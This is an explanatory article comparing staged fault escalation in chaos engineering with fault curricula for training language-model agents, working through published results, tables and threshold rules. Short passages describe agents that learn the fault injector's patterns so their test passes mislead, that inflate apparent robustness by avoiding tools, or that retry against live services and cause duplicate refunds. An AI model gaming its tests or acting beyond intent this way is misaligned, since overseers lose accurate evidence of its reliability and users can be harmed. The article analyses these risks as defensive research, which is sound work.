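AWS also recommends introducing the practice in stages, with one non-critical application for the first week or two, three to five applications over the next four to six weeks, and only then the rest of the organisation. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Introduces Chaos Engineering Framework and Recipes for Distributed Systems* (2025) reports similar advice from Google Cloud, which asks teams to sort their services by how much they could affect customers. Both take account of how important a service is, which a percentage alone does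 not, since 1% of a payment system may matter more than all of an internal newsletter.

Amazon gives clearer pass criteria in its advice on AI agents. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* tells teams to write down, for each fault, which fallback should start, how much loss of capability is acceptable and how long recovery should take. It also tells them to run the tests outside production at least once a month and block any release that fails. The criteria don't cover when to make a fault more severe.

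### What 50 practitioner sources recommend

The advice to start small is common beyond these companies, but less universal than it may appear. For *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues (2025) searched Google, DuckDuckGo and Bing for the principles and best practices of chaos engineering. They collected 450 results, removed duplicates to leave 181, and chose 50 published between 2019 and early 2024. These sources came from companies that use chaos engineering or sell tools for it, experienced software engineers, or people the field considers important. The review left out books and peer-reviewed papers, and 32 of the 50 sources came from the websites of companies that sell products.

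Of the 50 sources in the review, 35 discuss containing the impact of experiments, 21 discuss increasing the complexity of experiments gradually, and 16 discuss running them in production. Fossati and colleagues write that the sources recommend gradual escalation "almost unanimously", which is hard to reconcile with 21 out of 50 unless they mean only the sources that raise the subject. Of those 21 sources, 16 are from vendors' sites.

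The sources that favour gradual escalation suggest starting with a simple fault in part of a system, then adding more parts as confidence grows. One recommends changing a single variable at a time, which makes it easier to tell what caused a result. They disagree more about where to run the tests. Some argue that only production has realistic traffic, while others prefer a test environment because mistakes there do less harm.

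Only three of the review's 50 sources are listed under both gradual escalation and testing in production, so the review offers little direct support for Netflix's combination of the two. The other 47 sources don't necessarily disagree, since a source may support an idea without discussing it.

The review's research question was which chaos engineering concepts practitioners consider important. The researchers then discussed those concepts with staff at the chip company NXP Semiconductors, two people at a time, and asked for their opinions and experiences. Although the review has "Efficacy" in its title, it did not measure whether chaos engineering works, and the researchers did not compare outages, recovery times or the number of weaknesses found. They also acknowledge that practitioners may believe they follow a principle when they don't.

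### Does it find weaknesses, and does it prevent outages?

Good evidence shows that fault experiments find weaknesses. DiRT uncovered missing backups and an unusable emergency plan, and Netflix's automated experiments found problems that its engineers confirmed and repaired. The experiments' efficiency is still an open question. In his 2018 slides, Hochstein acknowledges that the Netflix team's own rules of thumb limited which experiments it ran. Without knowing how much effort each discovery took, or how the experiments compare with code review and ordinary testing, nobody can say how many of these weaknesses engineers could have found more easily.

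The evidence that experiments reduce outages is much weaker. *Another Journey of Chaos Engineering* (Wong and Burns, 2018) describes a team at the communications company Twilio that held a *game day*, a planned session of breaking things, in every development cycle. After launch, the system's traffic grew fiftyfold in two weeks without any issues. When an entire Amazon region later failed, the system behaved as designed, and the team's review found nothing to repair. These results are encouraging, but they are one team's account of its own success. The team also set aside time for repairs after every game day, and Wong and Burns don't compare the team with a similar one that ran no experiments.

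AWS cites an IBM report in which organisations with mature response capabilities restored service in about half the time. That figure covers incident response in general, so it doesn't show what chaos engineering contributed. AWS also says organisations have validated its approach of progressive expansion and automatic stops, but it doesn't name them or give any results.

A company with many services could test the claim directly by running fault experiments on a random half of them and comparing the two halves' outages over the next year. Suppose 20% of services normally have a serious outage each year, and the experiments reduce this to 10%. The company would need about 200 services in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual calculation for comparing two groups. LinkedIn has enough services for that, although outages that spread from one service to another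 would complicate the comparison.

### Is escalating in stages better than another order?

Neither the companies nor the review by Fossati and colleagues reports a controlled comparison of staged escalation with another order, so the case for stages rests on arithmetic and experience.

The arithmetic supports staged escalation most strongly on safety. If every affected request fails for five minutes, a test on 25% of users does as much harm as a complete outage of 1.25 minutes, compared with three seconds for a test on 1%. Starting at 1% is safer if the weakness is visible at that size.

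If the weakness appears only at 25%, the smaller stages delay its discovery without preventing any of that harm. Suppose engineers spend a week on each of three earlier stages, and the dependency fails by itself about once a year. The chance of a real failure during the delay is then nearly 6%. If such a failure would stop the service for an hour, waiting adds about 3.4 minutes of expected outage. Under these assumptions, weekly stages do less harm overall only if at least three-quarters of such weaknesses are visible at 1%. Completing all the stages in one day would reduce the expected outage from waiting to about 10 seconds, so starting small is much easier to justify when engineers can move on quickly.

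It is less clear whether staged tests are more informative. A sequence can show roughly where a system begins to fail, which a single large test can't. But a large failure may teach people things that no small one would. A practitioners' book on Safari Books Online argues for making big services fail because the faults reach every team, and teams investigate when the results differ from what they expected. Google's simulated earthquake similarly exposed flaws in phone lines and approval procedures as well as in software.

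Stitch Fix, an online clothing company, skipped the usual stages of adoption. In a talk, Wong and Burns recount that its platform team built random machine failures into a new system from the start, without telling the engineers who were moving their programs to it. When some asked why their programs kept disappearing, the team replied that machines sometimes fail and software should cope with it. Three months later, the team revealed that it had been deliberately shutting down machines in production, with no way to opt out. Wong admired the result, but the talk includes no outage figures. Because the faults hit individual machines, the case is better evidence against the need for a long voluntary phase than against limiting the scope of each fault.

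Starting small may help most by persuading people to take part. Hochstein wrote in a slide presentation, "It needs to be safe, or nobody will use it", and Google's organisers accepted easy tests for much the same reason. This is a good argument for starting with easy tests, but it doesn't show that going from mild faults to severe ones is the best technical order.

### False confidence and stalled programmes

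Critics of small tests can cite another incident in Google's *Emergency Response*. Engineers had tested a new feature thoroughly on a small part of the system, but the test did not include a rare configuration keyword that a later change used. Because that change seemed low-risk, it got a less strict trial before Google released it worldwide on a Friday, and systems across the company began crashing and restarting. The engineer responsible happened to notice complaints in a chat channel and reversed the change within five minutes, but some services took up to an hour to recover.

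A larger trial without the keyword would have passed too. Widening the scope helps only when the earlier test's scope was too narrow. Teams can therefore avoid false confidence by recording what a test covered, including the settings, the load and the type of failure, and treating anything else as untested.

A programme can also stall when engineers keep repeating small experiments because these are easy to approve and rarely cause trouble. Amazon's example schedule stops at 25%, and LinkedIn's page tests can remain on one account indefinitely. Google also schedules large exercises every year, and LinkedIn schedules them every business day, so they go ahead whether or not anyone feels ready to expand a smaller test.

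The O'Reilly book by Netflix engineers offers the Chaos Maturity Model, which helps organisations judge a programme's progress on two scales. *Sophistication* runs from manual experiments outside production to automated ones that can adjust their own scope, and *adoption* runs from unofficial use by a few enthusiasts to routine use across the company. A team could use the model to notice that it experiments often but only in the test environment. The model treats production testing as a sign of maturity, but the book doesn't show that organisations with higher ratings have fewer outages, and a team may have good reasons to stay at a lower level.

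### Systems that are too risky to test live

Even a small percentage can be too much when a single failure can do serious or permanent harm. Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026) applies fault testing to a bank's AI assistant. Its engineers first list the losses to prevent, such as an unauthorised payment, then identify the actions that could cause them and design tests for those actions. In one test, a customer says, "If I save $500 this month, I'll buy that $2,000 laptop", and the assistant must not buy the laptop. Another test adds five seconds to every call to the bank's systems, because the assistant might try to complete a payment after another part of the system has given up on that payment.

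Google's engineers run these tests before production. The method also lets them choose what to test first by the size of the possible loss instead of the mildness of the fault.

Test environments have some advantages over production. *Controlled Chaos Fault Injection Testing* describes how engineers at Riot Games use a lab to compress about ten years of natural failures into a few hours. At Twilio's first game day, held before the system launched, Burns shut down machines one after another until none were left. The team didn't see the impact until 45 minutes into the exercise. In production, an abort condition that relied on the same monitoring might have triggered just as late.

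Like the Netflix engineers, Krishnan warns that tests on a copy of the system may give less realistic results. Google's advice to its cloud customers reflects both concerns. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from failures* recommends a staging environment or sandbox, while the Google framework that InfoQ describes starts outside production and then moves to live traffic.

LinkedIn has a partial solution in what Kehoe calls *dark canaries*, which run new software in production without affecting the responses members receive, so engineers can put them under stress. A bank could do something similar by sending copies of real requests to an assistant that has no access to real accounts. The bank would learn how the assistant handles realistic requests and slow replies, but it would still have to test the real payment system's capacity separately.

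## How agent training already raises fault severity

An agent in training usually deals with simulated customers and a made-up database, so even a severe fault can't hurt anyone. The reason to start with mild faults is instead that an agent that fails every attempt earns no reward, so reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen. Some researchers therefore use a *fault curriculum*, a training schedule that changes how often, how widely or how severely faults occur. Others inject the same mix of faults throughout training. The one direct comparison of the two approaches found only a small difference.

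### A robot hand and its widening simulator

Robotics researchers often train a robot's control program in a simulator, which never matches the real world exactly. *Domain randomization* deals with the mismatch by varying properties such as friction, mass and sensor noise from one attempt to the next. A program that handles a wide range of frictions is more likely to handle the friction of a real object. But if the range is very wide from the start, the program may hardly ever succeed.

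*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes *automatic domain randomization*, an OpenAI algorithm that widens a property's range automatically. The algorithm tests the program at the edge of the current range. It moves the edge outward if average performance there is above an upper threshold, and back in if performance is below a lower one.

Suppose friction can vary between 0.8 and 1.2 times its normal value, and the thresholds are 80% and 40% success. If the hand succeeds in 85% of trials at 1.2, the upper edge moves to 1.25. If it then succeeds in only 35% of trials at 1.25, the edge returns to 1.2. Testing at the edge keeps good results in the easy middle of the range from hiding failures at the hardest setting.

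The robot hand trained only in simulation but could solve a Rubik's cube in the real world. Akkaya and colleagues report that widening the ranges greatly improved the transfer from simulator to robot. Control programs with a memory also showed signs of learning about an unfamiliar environment while acting in it.

### How NoisyAgent decides when to make faults worse

Chen and colleagues used a similar rule for language-model agents in May 2026. Their method, NoisyAgent, trains agents for jobs such as handling returns and ordering food. The agent talks to a simulated customer and calls tools, while another language model adds the faults. A tool may return an error, a truncated answer, wrong information or a lot of irrelevant detail. The customer may be vague, ramble or make conflicting requests. The task's goal stays the same and remains achievable, because an impossible task would penalise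 the agent for failures it couldn't avoid.

At first, every rollout is clean. Later, the agent attempts each task many times in parallel, with faults in only some of the attempts. To decide which behaviour to strengthen, the training algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of other rollouts of the same task:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the agent's behaviour in a rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. NoisyAgent calculates advantages separately for clean and faulted rollouts. Suppose the agent succeeds in 24 of 32 clean rollouts and 8 of 32 faulted ones, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

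| Rollout | Advantage in one mixed group | Advantage in separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, succeeded | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Clean, failed | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Faulted, succeeded | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Faulted, failed | −1.00 | −0.58 |

In a mixed group, failing with a broken tool is penalized as heavily as failing with working tools. The faulted rollouts would receive 24 penalties and only eight rewards of the same size, so training would mostly discourage what the agent did in them, including sensible attempts to recover. With separate groups, the rewards and penalties balance within each group, and a success under faults gets three times the weight of a success with working tools.

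NoisyAgent also uses the two groups to decide when to make the faults more severe. It subtracts the success rate of the faulted rollouts from that of the clean ones, and raises the level for a type of fault when the gap is below 0.05, or five percentage points. In this example, the gap is 50 points, so the faults stay as they are. If the agent later succeeds in 80% of clean rollouts and 77% of faulted ones, the gap is three points, and NoisyAgent raises the level. The clean rollouts serve as a control group, as in ChAP's experiments, but the agent also learns from them.

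Each increase adds faults to more rollouts, up to a limit of half, and makes the faults harder. In chaos engineering terms, NoisyAgent raises scope and intensity together. For tools, "harder" means that calls go wrong more often within a faulted rollout. Chen and colleagues don't describe a progression from, say, a short delay to a complete outage. They also don't describe a way to make the faults milder again, as the robot-hand algorithm could.

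### What the agents gained

Chen and colleagues trained two open Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. They compared NoisyAgent with training the same models without faults, using three standard algorithms. The fairest comparison is with GSPO, because NoisyAgent uses GSPO and adds faults. The table shows average success rates, in percent, over six kinds of task.

| Model and training | Tests without faults | Tests with faults |
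|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, untrained | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| 8 billion, GSPO | 28.6 | 22.1 |
| 8 billion, NoisyAgent | 29.9 | 25.9 |
| 32 billion parameters, untrained | 28.7 | 21.5 |
| 32 billion, GSPO | 35.9 | 27.5 |
| 32 billion, NoisyAgent | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training with faults raised the smaller model's score on tests with faults by 3.8 points and the larger model's by 4.7. Both also improved by one or two points on ordinary tests. Faults still lowered the smaller model's score by about four points, compared with six and a half after GSPO training.

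On delivery tasks, the smaller model at first did about as well with either method, and its performance may even have dropped slightly when the faults began. The advantage appeared later, as the faults became harder.

In one faulted test, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse from two orders. The untrained model checked the customer's identity and found both orders, but then started recommending desk lamps and never made the returns. The NoisyAgent model returned both items. Under faults, the NoisyAgent model succeeded on 23 retail tasks that the untrained model failed. In 78% of those tasks, the untrained model had gathered all the necessary information but didn't take the final action. The comparison doesn't include the GSPO model, so ordinary training might have corrected this too.

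On retail tasks with faults, the GSPO model made 13.7 tool calls per attempt and the NoisyAgent model made 11.4. Without faults, both made about seven. The NoisyAgent model therefore seems to have wasted fewer calls when tools were faulty.

### Clean rollouts mattered more than the schedule

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered, but only for the smaller model and only on food-delivery tasks.

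| Training | Test with faults | Test without faults |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| Faults at a fixed level, without the schedule | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| No faults | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Faults in every rollout | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| No training | 11.75 | 13.75 |

The agent trained with faults in every rollout did worse than the one trained without faults, even on the test that included faults. It scored only 1.5 points more than the untrained model. Keeping some rollouts fault-free mattered far more than the schedule. Removing the fault-free rollouts lowered the score under faults by 8.25 points, while replacing the schedule with a fixed level of faults lowered it by only 1.5. The fixed level therefore kept 4 of the 5.5 points that the full method gained over training without faults.

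The schedule's 1.5-point contribution could easily be due to chance. The scores are consistent with 100 tasks attempted four times each, which would make the difference six successes in 400 attempts. If the attempts were independent, its standard error would be about 2.9 points. The loss from putting faults in every rollout is about three standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to chance. Neither comparison accounts for variation between training runs, which the paper doesn't report. A single run took three to five days, and the smaller model needed 32 GPUs, so repeating every variant would have been expensive.

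It is also unclear what caused the large drop. With faults in every rollout, there is no clean success rate, so NoisyAgent can't calculate the gap that controls its schedule. The paper doesn't report whether or how the faults became harder in that run. The agent also had at least twice as many faulted rollouts as the full method allows, and presumably no clean warm-up. Any of these changes could account for part of the drop. The paper also doesn't report how severe the fixed faults were in the run without a schedule, and a different fixed level might have matched or beaten the full method.

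The results may not carry over to other tasks or faults. For the smaller model, delivery was one of the two kinds of task where NoisyAgent improved the score most over GSPO. According to the paper's appendix, the agents were trained and tested on the same six kinds of task. The faults in the AgentNoiseBench benchmark, which several of the researchers helped create, closely resemble those used in training. Every faulted score combines broken tools with difficult customers, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from handling tool failures. The appendix lists 32 rollouts per task, while the main text gives 64.

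*Agent-Reflex* provides a partial outside check on NoisyAgent, which it rebuilt with the smaller model and tested on other benchmarks. The rebuilt version scored 35.6 on BFCL V4, a tool-calling test, compared with 40.4 for the untrained model. On ACEBench, another tool-calling test, it scored 52.0 against 54.0, though it did slightly better than the untrained model on a third. The faults may not have caused the losses, because narrow training on a few kinds of task can have the same effect. A copy trained on the same tasks without faults would have helped to settle this.

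### A fixed failure rate on every tool call

In March 2026, Wu, Sun and colleagues tested a simpler approach in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. During training, every tool call had the same chance of returning a message that the tool was not available. The agents planned trips by searching a local database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. A plan succeeded only if it made sense and met all of the customer's requirements, such as the budget and room type. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model at several failure rates between 0% and 10%, with all other settings unchanged.

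At error rates up to 5%, the final success rate hardly changed. At 10%, the model learned more slowly and less steadily, and its test results were clearly worse on every measure. Wu and colleagues conclude that the errors kept the agent from completing enough successful plans to learn from.

A 10% failure rate per call would affect most rollouts, because planning a trip takes many calls. The successful plans collected before this stage of training used 9.2 calls on average. At that length, about 38% of rollouts would include at least one error at the 5% rate, and about 62% at the 10% rate. NoisyAgent, by comparison, never puts faults in more than half of its rollouts. The algorithm also compared all eight attempts at a task in one group, so at the 10% rate an agent would often have received credit for encountering fewer tool errors by chance.

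The wording of the error may have made the task harder. At the 10% failure rate, a second call would have worked nine times out of ten, but the agent received a message that the tool was unavailable. The study's published prompt also instructs agents to treat all tool output as authoritative, so an agent that followed it might have given up on a tool it only needed to call again.

Wu and colleagues tested the finished models only without faults, so their experiment shows how much training with faults hurt performance under those conditions, but not whether it helped the models cope with broken tools. The travel model trained at the 10% rate may have coped better or worse than the others. The NoisyAgent results on delivery tasks show how much a test without faults can miss. Compared with training without faults, the full method gained only one point on the test without faults but 5.5 points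 on the test with them.

Another experiment in the study gives some indirect evidence about staging. The 3-billion-parameter model succeeded on 49.9% of test tasks after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard tasks, but on only 25.9% after training on hard tasks alone. The agent seemed to need some attempts that it could complete, which NoisyAgent's clean rollouts also provide.

The other experiment staged the reward, giving partial credit at first and later rewarding only complete success. Of the study's four reward schemes, this one worked best for the 1.5B and 3B parameter models. It worked worst for the 7B model, which reached 57.0%, compared with 62.8% with partial credit throughout. Fault curricula might likewise help weaker models more than stronger ones, but the researchers didn't test staged faults.

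### A fault curriculum for a much larger model

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a fault curriculum for a 560-billion-parameter model trained in more than 10,000 simulated environments. Meituan starts with mild faults and compares the model's performance on the same task with and without them. When the model handles the faults well enough, Meituan makes them harder and more varied.

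This is essentially NoisyAgent's rule, and the two projects aren't independent, since several of NoisyAgent's developers worked at Meituan. Meituan published its report first, in January 2026, and tested the model on two of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues later used, τ²-Bench for customer service and VitaBench for everyday services such as food delivery.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without faults | Trained with faults |
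|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench with faults | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with faults | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |

Ordinary training improved the model's scores much more on clean tests than on faulted ones. On τ²-Bench, for example, it added 8.3 points without faults and only 3.4 with them. Training with faults added another 4.9 points to the faulted τ²-Bench score and 7.2 to the faulted VitaBench score, with no loss on the clean tests. Faults still lowered the τ²-Bench score by 21 points after this training.

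These results suggest that training with faults can also help a model far larger than those in the other studies. They don't show that the faults had to increase in stages, because Meituan reports no comparison with a fixed level of faults. It also doesn't give the threshold for moving to the next stage.

### Training with faults but no stages

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary domain randomization to tool use. They started with 4,000 training examples in which a model has to choose a tool and fill in its parameters, then altered them in 16 ways, such as putting typos in the request or adding a decoy tool with the same name as the right one. The mix stayed the same throughout training. One 3-billion-parameter model trained only on altered examples, and another trained on a roughly even mixture of altered and clean ones.

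Leaving out the clean examples did no visible harm in this case. On clean tests, the model trained only on altered examples reached 64.3% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for the model trained on the mixture and 63.8% for a model trained without alterations. The test had only 199 examples, and each figure has a margin of error of 6.5 points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. But a loss as large as NoisyAgent's would have been obvious. There, putting faults in every rollout reduced the score on clean delivery tasks by nearly a third.

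The kind of fault may explain the difference. Despite a typing error or a decoy tool, the agent can still reach the right answer in a single step. In a long task, each unreliable tool gives the agent another chance to fail before it earns any reward.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the model trained only on altered examples with a fault it hadn't practised. They replaced the result of its first tool call with an error, such as a timeout. The model closed about 27% of the performance gap that these errors had caused in the model trained without alterations. They had expected no improvement, and they suggest that the training made the model more likely to retry.

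The test may exaggerate the value of that habit, because a model gets full credit if it retries with the correct tool, whichever error it received. *Agent-Reflex* groups real tool errors into eight families by their outward form, such as timeouts and rate limits, and lists a suitable response to each. It warns that repeating the same call isn't enough after authentication or permission errors, which made up about 18% of its sample.

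*Agent-Reflex* uses a fixed share of faulted rollouts, two of the eight attempts at each task. Its researchers tried other shares, which they don't list, and found no consistent advantage. This fits the small difference the schedule made in NoisyAgent's delivery test.

Unlike NoisyAgent, *Agent-Reflex* compares clean and faulted rollouts in a single group. With only two faulted rollouts per task, a separate group for them would often provide no learning signal, because two successes or two failures earn equal rewards and so have zero advantage. An agent with a 30% chance of succeeding under faults would produce such a tie in 58% of tasks. A mixed group avoids that problem but penalises the agent for failures that the faults made more likely. The better choice may therefore depend on the number of faulted rollouts per task.

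All eight fault families were equally likely to appear in the environments used to collect examples of recovery. Server failures accounted for 34% of the real errors and lost network connections for only 0.3%, but the agent needs enough examples of both to learn how to respond. Monocle, Netflix's tool for choosing experiments, instead gives the highest priority to dependencies that many requests use.

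On AgentNoiseBench, *Agent-Reflex* scored 29.1 overall and NoisyAgent scored 25.9. This lead isn't evidence that *Agent-Reflex*'s fixed share of faults works better than NoisyAgent's schedule, because the *Agent-Reflex* model also learned from worked examples of recovery and received feedback on individual decisions. NoisyAgent scored higher on the VitaBench half of the benchmark, 14.2 to 12.3.

### A method from robotics

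These methods do not appear to come from chaos engineering. The reference lists of Chen and colleagues, Wu and colleagues and *Agent-Reflex* contain no titles on the subject. Chen and colleagues cite work on domain randomization as an inspiration, and Zhou and colleagues say they modeled their training method on it. Meituan cites no source in its description of the curriculum. NoisyAgent compares clean and faulted rollouts much as ChAP compares two groups of users, but NoisyAgent's developers probably arrived at the idea independently.

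## What the practice suggests for training agents

Most parts of a chaos experiment have a counterpart in agent training, but several work differently there. In the table, a *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved earlier in training.

| Chaos engineering | Agent training | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Steady state, such as stream starts per second | Success rate on tasks without faults | It should rise during training, not just stay level |
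| Control group | Clean rollouts | The agent learns from them as well |
| Scope | Share of rollouts, tools and calls that receive a fault | A small share of calls can affect most rollouts |
| Intensity | How long faults last, how many occur, and how hard they are to notice | A fault can be mild for one agent and severe for another |
| Promotion gate | Success under faults close to success without them | A very weak agent can meet this condition |
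| Abort | Suspend the faults and restore a checkpoint | Suspending the faults alone doesn't undo what the agent learned from them |
| Repair between experiments | Learning from the faulted rollouts | Nobody has to find the cause of a failure |

### What faults can damage in a sandbox

Researchers can test an agent on the next stage's faults before training it on them, because a simulated failure hurts nobody. They can freeze a copy of the agent so that it doesn't learn during the test, run it under those faults, and see how well it copes. Netflix's engineers lacked this option because trying the next stage meant exposing more viewers to the faults.

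Severe faults can still spoil a training run, because the agent learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. The table shows how often a whole group would fail if all tasks were equally hard.

| Success rate under faults | All 8 faulted rollouts fail | All 16 fail | All 32 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 52% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Real tasks vary in difficulty, so an average success rate of 10% may include many tasks that the agent never completes.

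An agent's success rate under faults may matter more than the fault rate. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model in a simulated back office, where each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of a fault and no rollouts were exempt. When faults were drawn independently, the agent's success rate on validation tasks with faults averaged 59% over training. On the final test with faults, it reached 62%, compared with 56% for an agent trained without them. Wu and colleagues' travel-planning agent, however, learned poorly when only 10% of its calls failed. The two projects differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that Sakib's agent kept succeeding often enough to learn.

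Training can also destroy skills the agent already had. *Bench2Robust* used a penalty to keep the model close to its starting point and reports that without it, training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations as the agent's repetition rate passed 80%. The faults may not have caused this, but a rise in repeated calls is an easy warning sign to monitor.

At Netflix, removing a fault usually restores the service. But an agent keeps the weight changes from training after the faults stop, much as an overloaded service can stay overloaded after the original problem is gone. Researchers need a checkpoint to return to, so the interval between checkpoints limits how much computing time a bad stage can waste.

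### Learning the injector's habits

An ordinary retry function doesn't change between chaos experiments, but an agent trained on thousands of rollouts with injected faults can learn the patterns of the program that injects them. If it does, passing may be weak evidence of how it would handle real faults.

The *Bench2Robust* injector never produces more than two random failures in a row on the same tool, so the third call works unless the tool is blocked for the whole task. An agent could do well by trying each call up to three times, but that is a poor rule when a service is down for an hour or blocks clients for sending too many requests.

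In the same injector, a call that reports an error never takes effect, so retrying is always safe. The researchers acknowledge that this is a simplification. A real payment system can issue a refund and then time out before confirming it, and an agent that retries may refund the customer twice. Sakib built a fault like this, where a change takes effect but the tool reports a timeout. He used this fault, and another that removes one field from an answer, only for testing. Such *held-out* faults are a good check on learned habits because the agent has not practised handling them.

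The danger is greater when an agent trains with live tools, because its mistakes can then harm outsiders. Training also puts a heavy load on outside services. Chen and colleagues collected 2,048 rollouts for each training step, and if each made 11 calls to an outside service, one step would send about 22,500 requests. *Bench2Robust* warns that training for persistence could encourage excessive retrying against real services. More generally, *Agents of Chaos*, a three-week study in February 2026, reports security and privacy weaknesses in agents in realistic deployment settings.

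Training with live tools calls for Netflix's precautions: test accounts first, a cap on the combined requests of all rollouts, and an automatic stop. The injector also has to block a call before it reaches the tool. If it lets a real refund go through and then replaces the confirmation with a false timeout, the agent may retry and pay the refund twice.

### How a low fault rate reaches most rollouts

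A 5% fault rate sounds like a small scope, and for a service that answers one request at a time it is. An agent may make 20 calls in one task, and each is another chance to meet a fault. If faults occur independently, the share of rollouts with at least one is:

1 − (1 − fault rate)<sup>number of calls</sup>

| Chance of a fault per call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
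| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 25% | 76% | 94% | over 99% |

To keep faults out of 90% of 20-call rollouts, researchers would have to lower the rate to about 0.5% per call.

The same fault rate also affects some tasks more than others. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applied chaos engineering to agents in four simulated domains. Without faults, scheduling tasks took an average of 2.1 tool calls and travel tasks took 5.4. At a fault rate of 20% per call, about 37% of scheduling attempts and 70% of travel attempts of those lengths would encounter at least one fault. Raising the rate for all tasks together during training would therefore make long tasks harder much faster than short ones.

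Small weaknesses add up in the same way. The simpler of Gupta's two agent designs recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it encountered (81%). If an agent with that recovery rate made 20 calls per task, each with a 10% chance of a fault, and any unrecovered fault ruined the task, it would fail about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

The agent can also reduce its exposure to faults by making fewer tool calls. Chen and colleagues measured a drop from 13.7 to 11.4 calls on retail tasks. At a fault rate of 5% per call, that drop alone would reduce the share of attempts with a fault from 50% to 44%. Some of an apparent gain in robustness could therefore come from avoiding tools, which can be efficient but can also mean that the agent is guessing.

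*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in a test of agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Of 450 runs assigned to the fault condition, 55 met no fault, in some cases because the agent answered without calling any tool. Faults lowered the average task score by 60% over all the runs, and by 67% when those 55 were left out.

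Neither figure is ideal for a promotion gate. The first understates the effect of the faults, and the second excludes runs partly because of the agent's choices. Setting a number of faults per rollout, instead of a rate per call, would make exposure much more even. Researchers would still need to record which faults occurred, since an agent may never call the tool that is due to fail.

### When a small gap means nothing

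Chen and colleagues' rule is to make faults harder once the gap between clean and faulted success falls below five percentage points. This works only if the agent succeeds on enough clean tasks for a gap that large to be possible. An agent that succeeds on 2% of clean tasks always passes, even if it fails every faulted one, so the program would make the faults harder for an agent that can barely do the tasks without them.

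Chen and colleagues' own results include agents this weak. Before training, their smaller model succeeded at travel tasks 1.75% of the time without faults and 0.75% of the time with them. Faults removed more than half of its successes, but the gap was only one percentage point. The rule could easily misfire on a gap like this, though these are test scores and don't show that it did so in training.

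The simplest remedy is an absolute floor, a success rate the agent must reach before the faults get worse. In the *Bench2Robust* curriculum, the agent can leave the first phase only after its average reward stays above 0.25 for three iterations, and the next two phases require a pass rate above 25%.

A success-rate floor can also be too high. The smaller model that Chen and colleagues trained with faults succeeded on only 22% of clean delivery tasks at the end of training. If its training tasks were about as hard, a 25% floor would have kept faults out entirely, even though training with them raised its delivery score on faulted tests by 5.5 points. The right floor depends on how many faulted rollouts each task gets. With 32 rollouts, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time will usually have at least one success to learn from, but with eight it often won't.

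A ratio would also be fairer than a fixed gap. A five-point drop is a small loss for an agent that succeeds on 90% of clean tasks, but it is half of all successes for one that succeeds on 10%. On the tests by Chen and colleagues, the two models trained without faults kept 76% and 77% of their average clean success when faults appeared, while the two trained with faults kept 85% and 86%. A possible threshold is therefore 80%, which would separate the two groups.

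#### How noisy the gap is

Any of these rules can also pass an agent by luck. The standard error of the gap is roughly

√[p(1 − p) × (1/n<sub>clean</sub> + 1/n<sub>faulted</sub>)]

where p is the success rate and each n is a number of rollouts. With 2,048 independent rollouts and a success rate of 20%, the standard error is about 1.8 points if half the rollouts are faulted, and about 2.9 if only a tenth are. The gap is therefore hardest to measure early in the schedule, when few rollouts have faults.

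Suppose the agent's true success rate is 20% on clean rollouts and 12% on faulted ones, a gap of eight points. If a tenth of the rollouts have faults, the measured gap will fall below five points in about 11% of training steps. A program that checks after every step and moves on the first time the gap is below five points has about a 69% chance of moving on within ten steps. If half the rollouts have faults, the chance is about 27%. Repeated checks cause the same problem for an abort condition. A sequential test would help, as would a rule that requires several passes in a row.

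The 2,048 rollouts aren't fully independent either, because they come from only 32 tasks, and faults may hurt some tasks much more than others. If the true loss varies between tasks with a standard deviation of ten points, the choice of tasks contributes its own standard error of 1.8 points, which raises the total in the half-faulted case from 1.8 to about 2.5.

A rollout can also look better than others merely because it met fewer faults, so Sakib gave all eight rollouts of a task the same fault schedule. At the end of training, these agents scored 5.1 points higher under faults than agents whose rollouts had separate schedules. They scored higher in all three pairs of runs, but the method did not achieve the improvement in the learning curve that Sakib had registered in advance as its main test.

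Shared schedules are a disadvantage for a promotion gate. Before training, differences between schedules explained 33% to 38% of the variation in reward on the same task. When they explain 35%, eight rollouts that share a schedule provide about as much information about the average success rate as 2.3 independent ones. To avoid this, researchers can share schedules during training and draw a new one for each rollout when they test the agent.

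### Which faults are severe?

A schedule that goes from mild faults to severe ones must rank them by severity. Experiments with agents suggest that the obvious ranking is often wrong. It treats a short answer as milder than a slow one, and a complete failure as the most severe fault.

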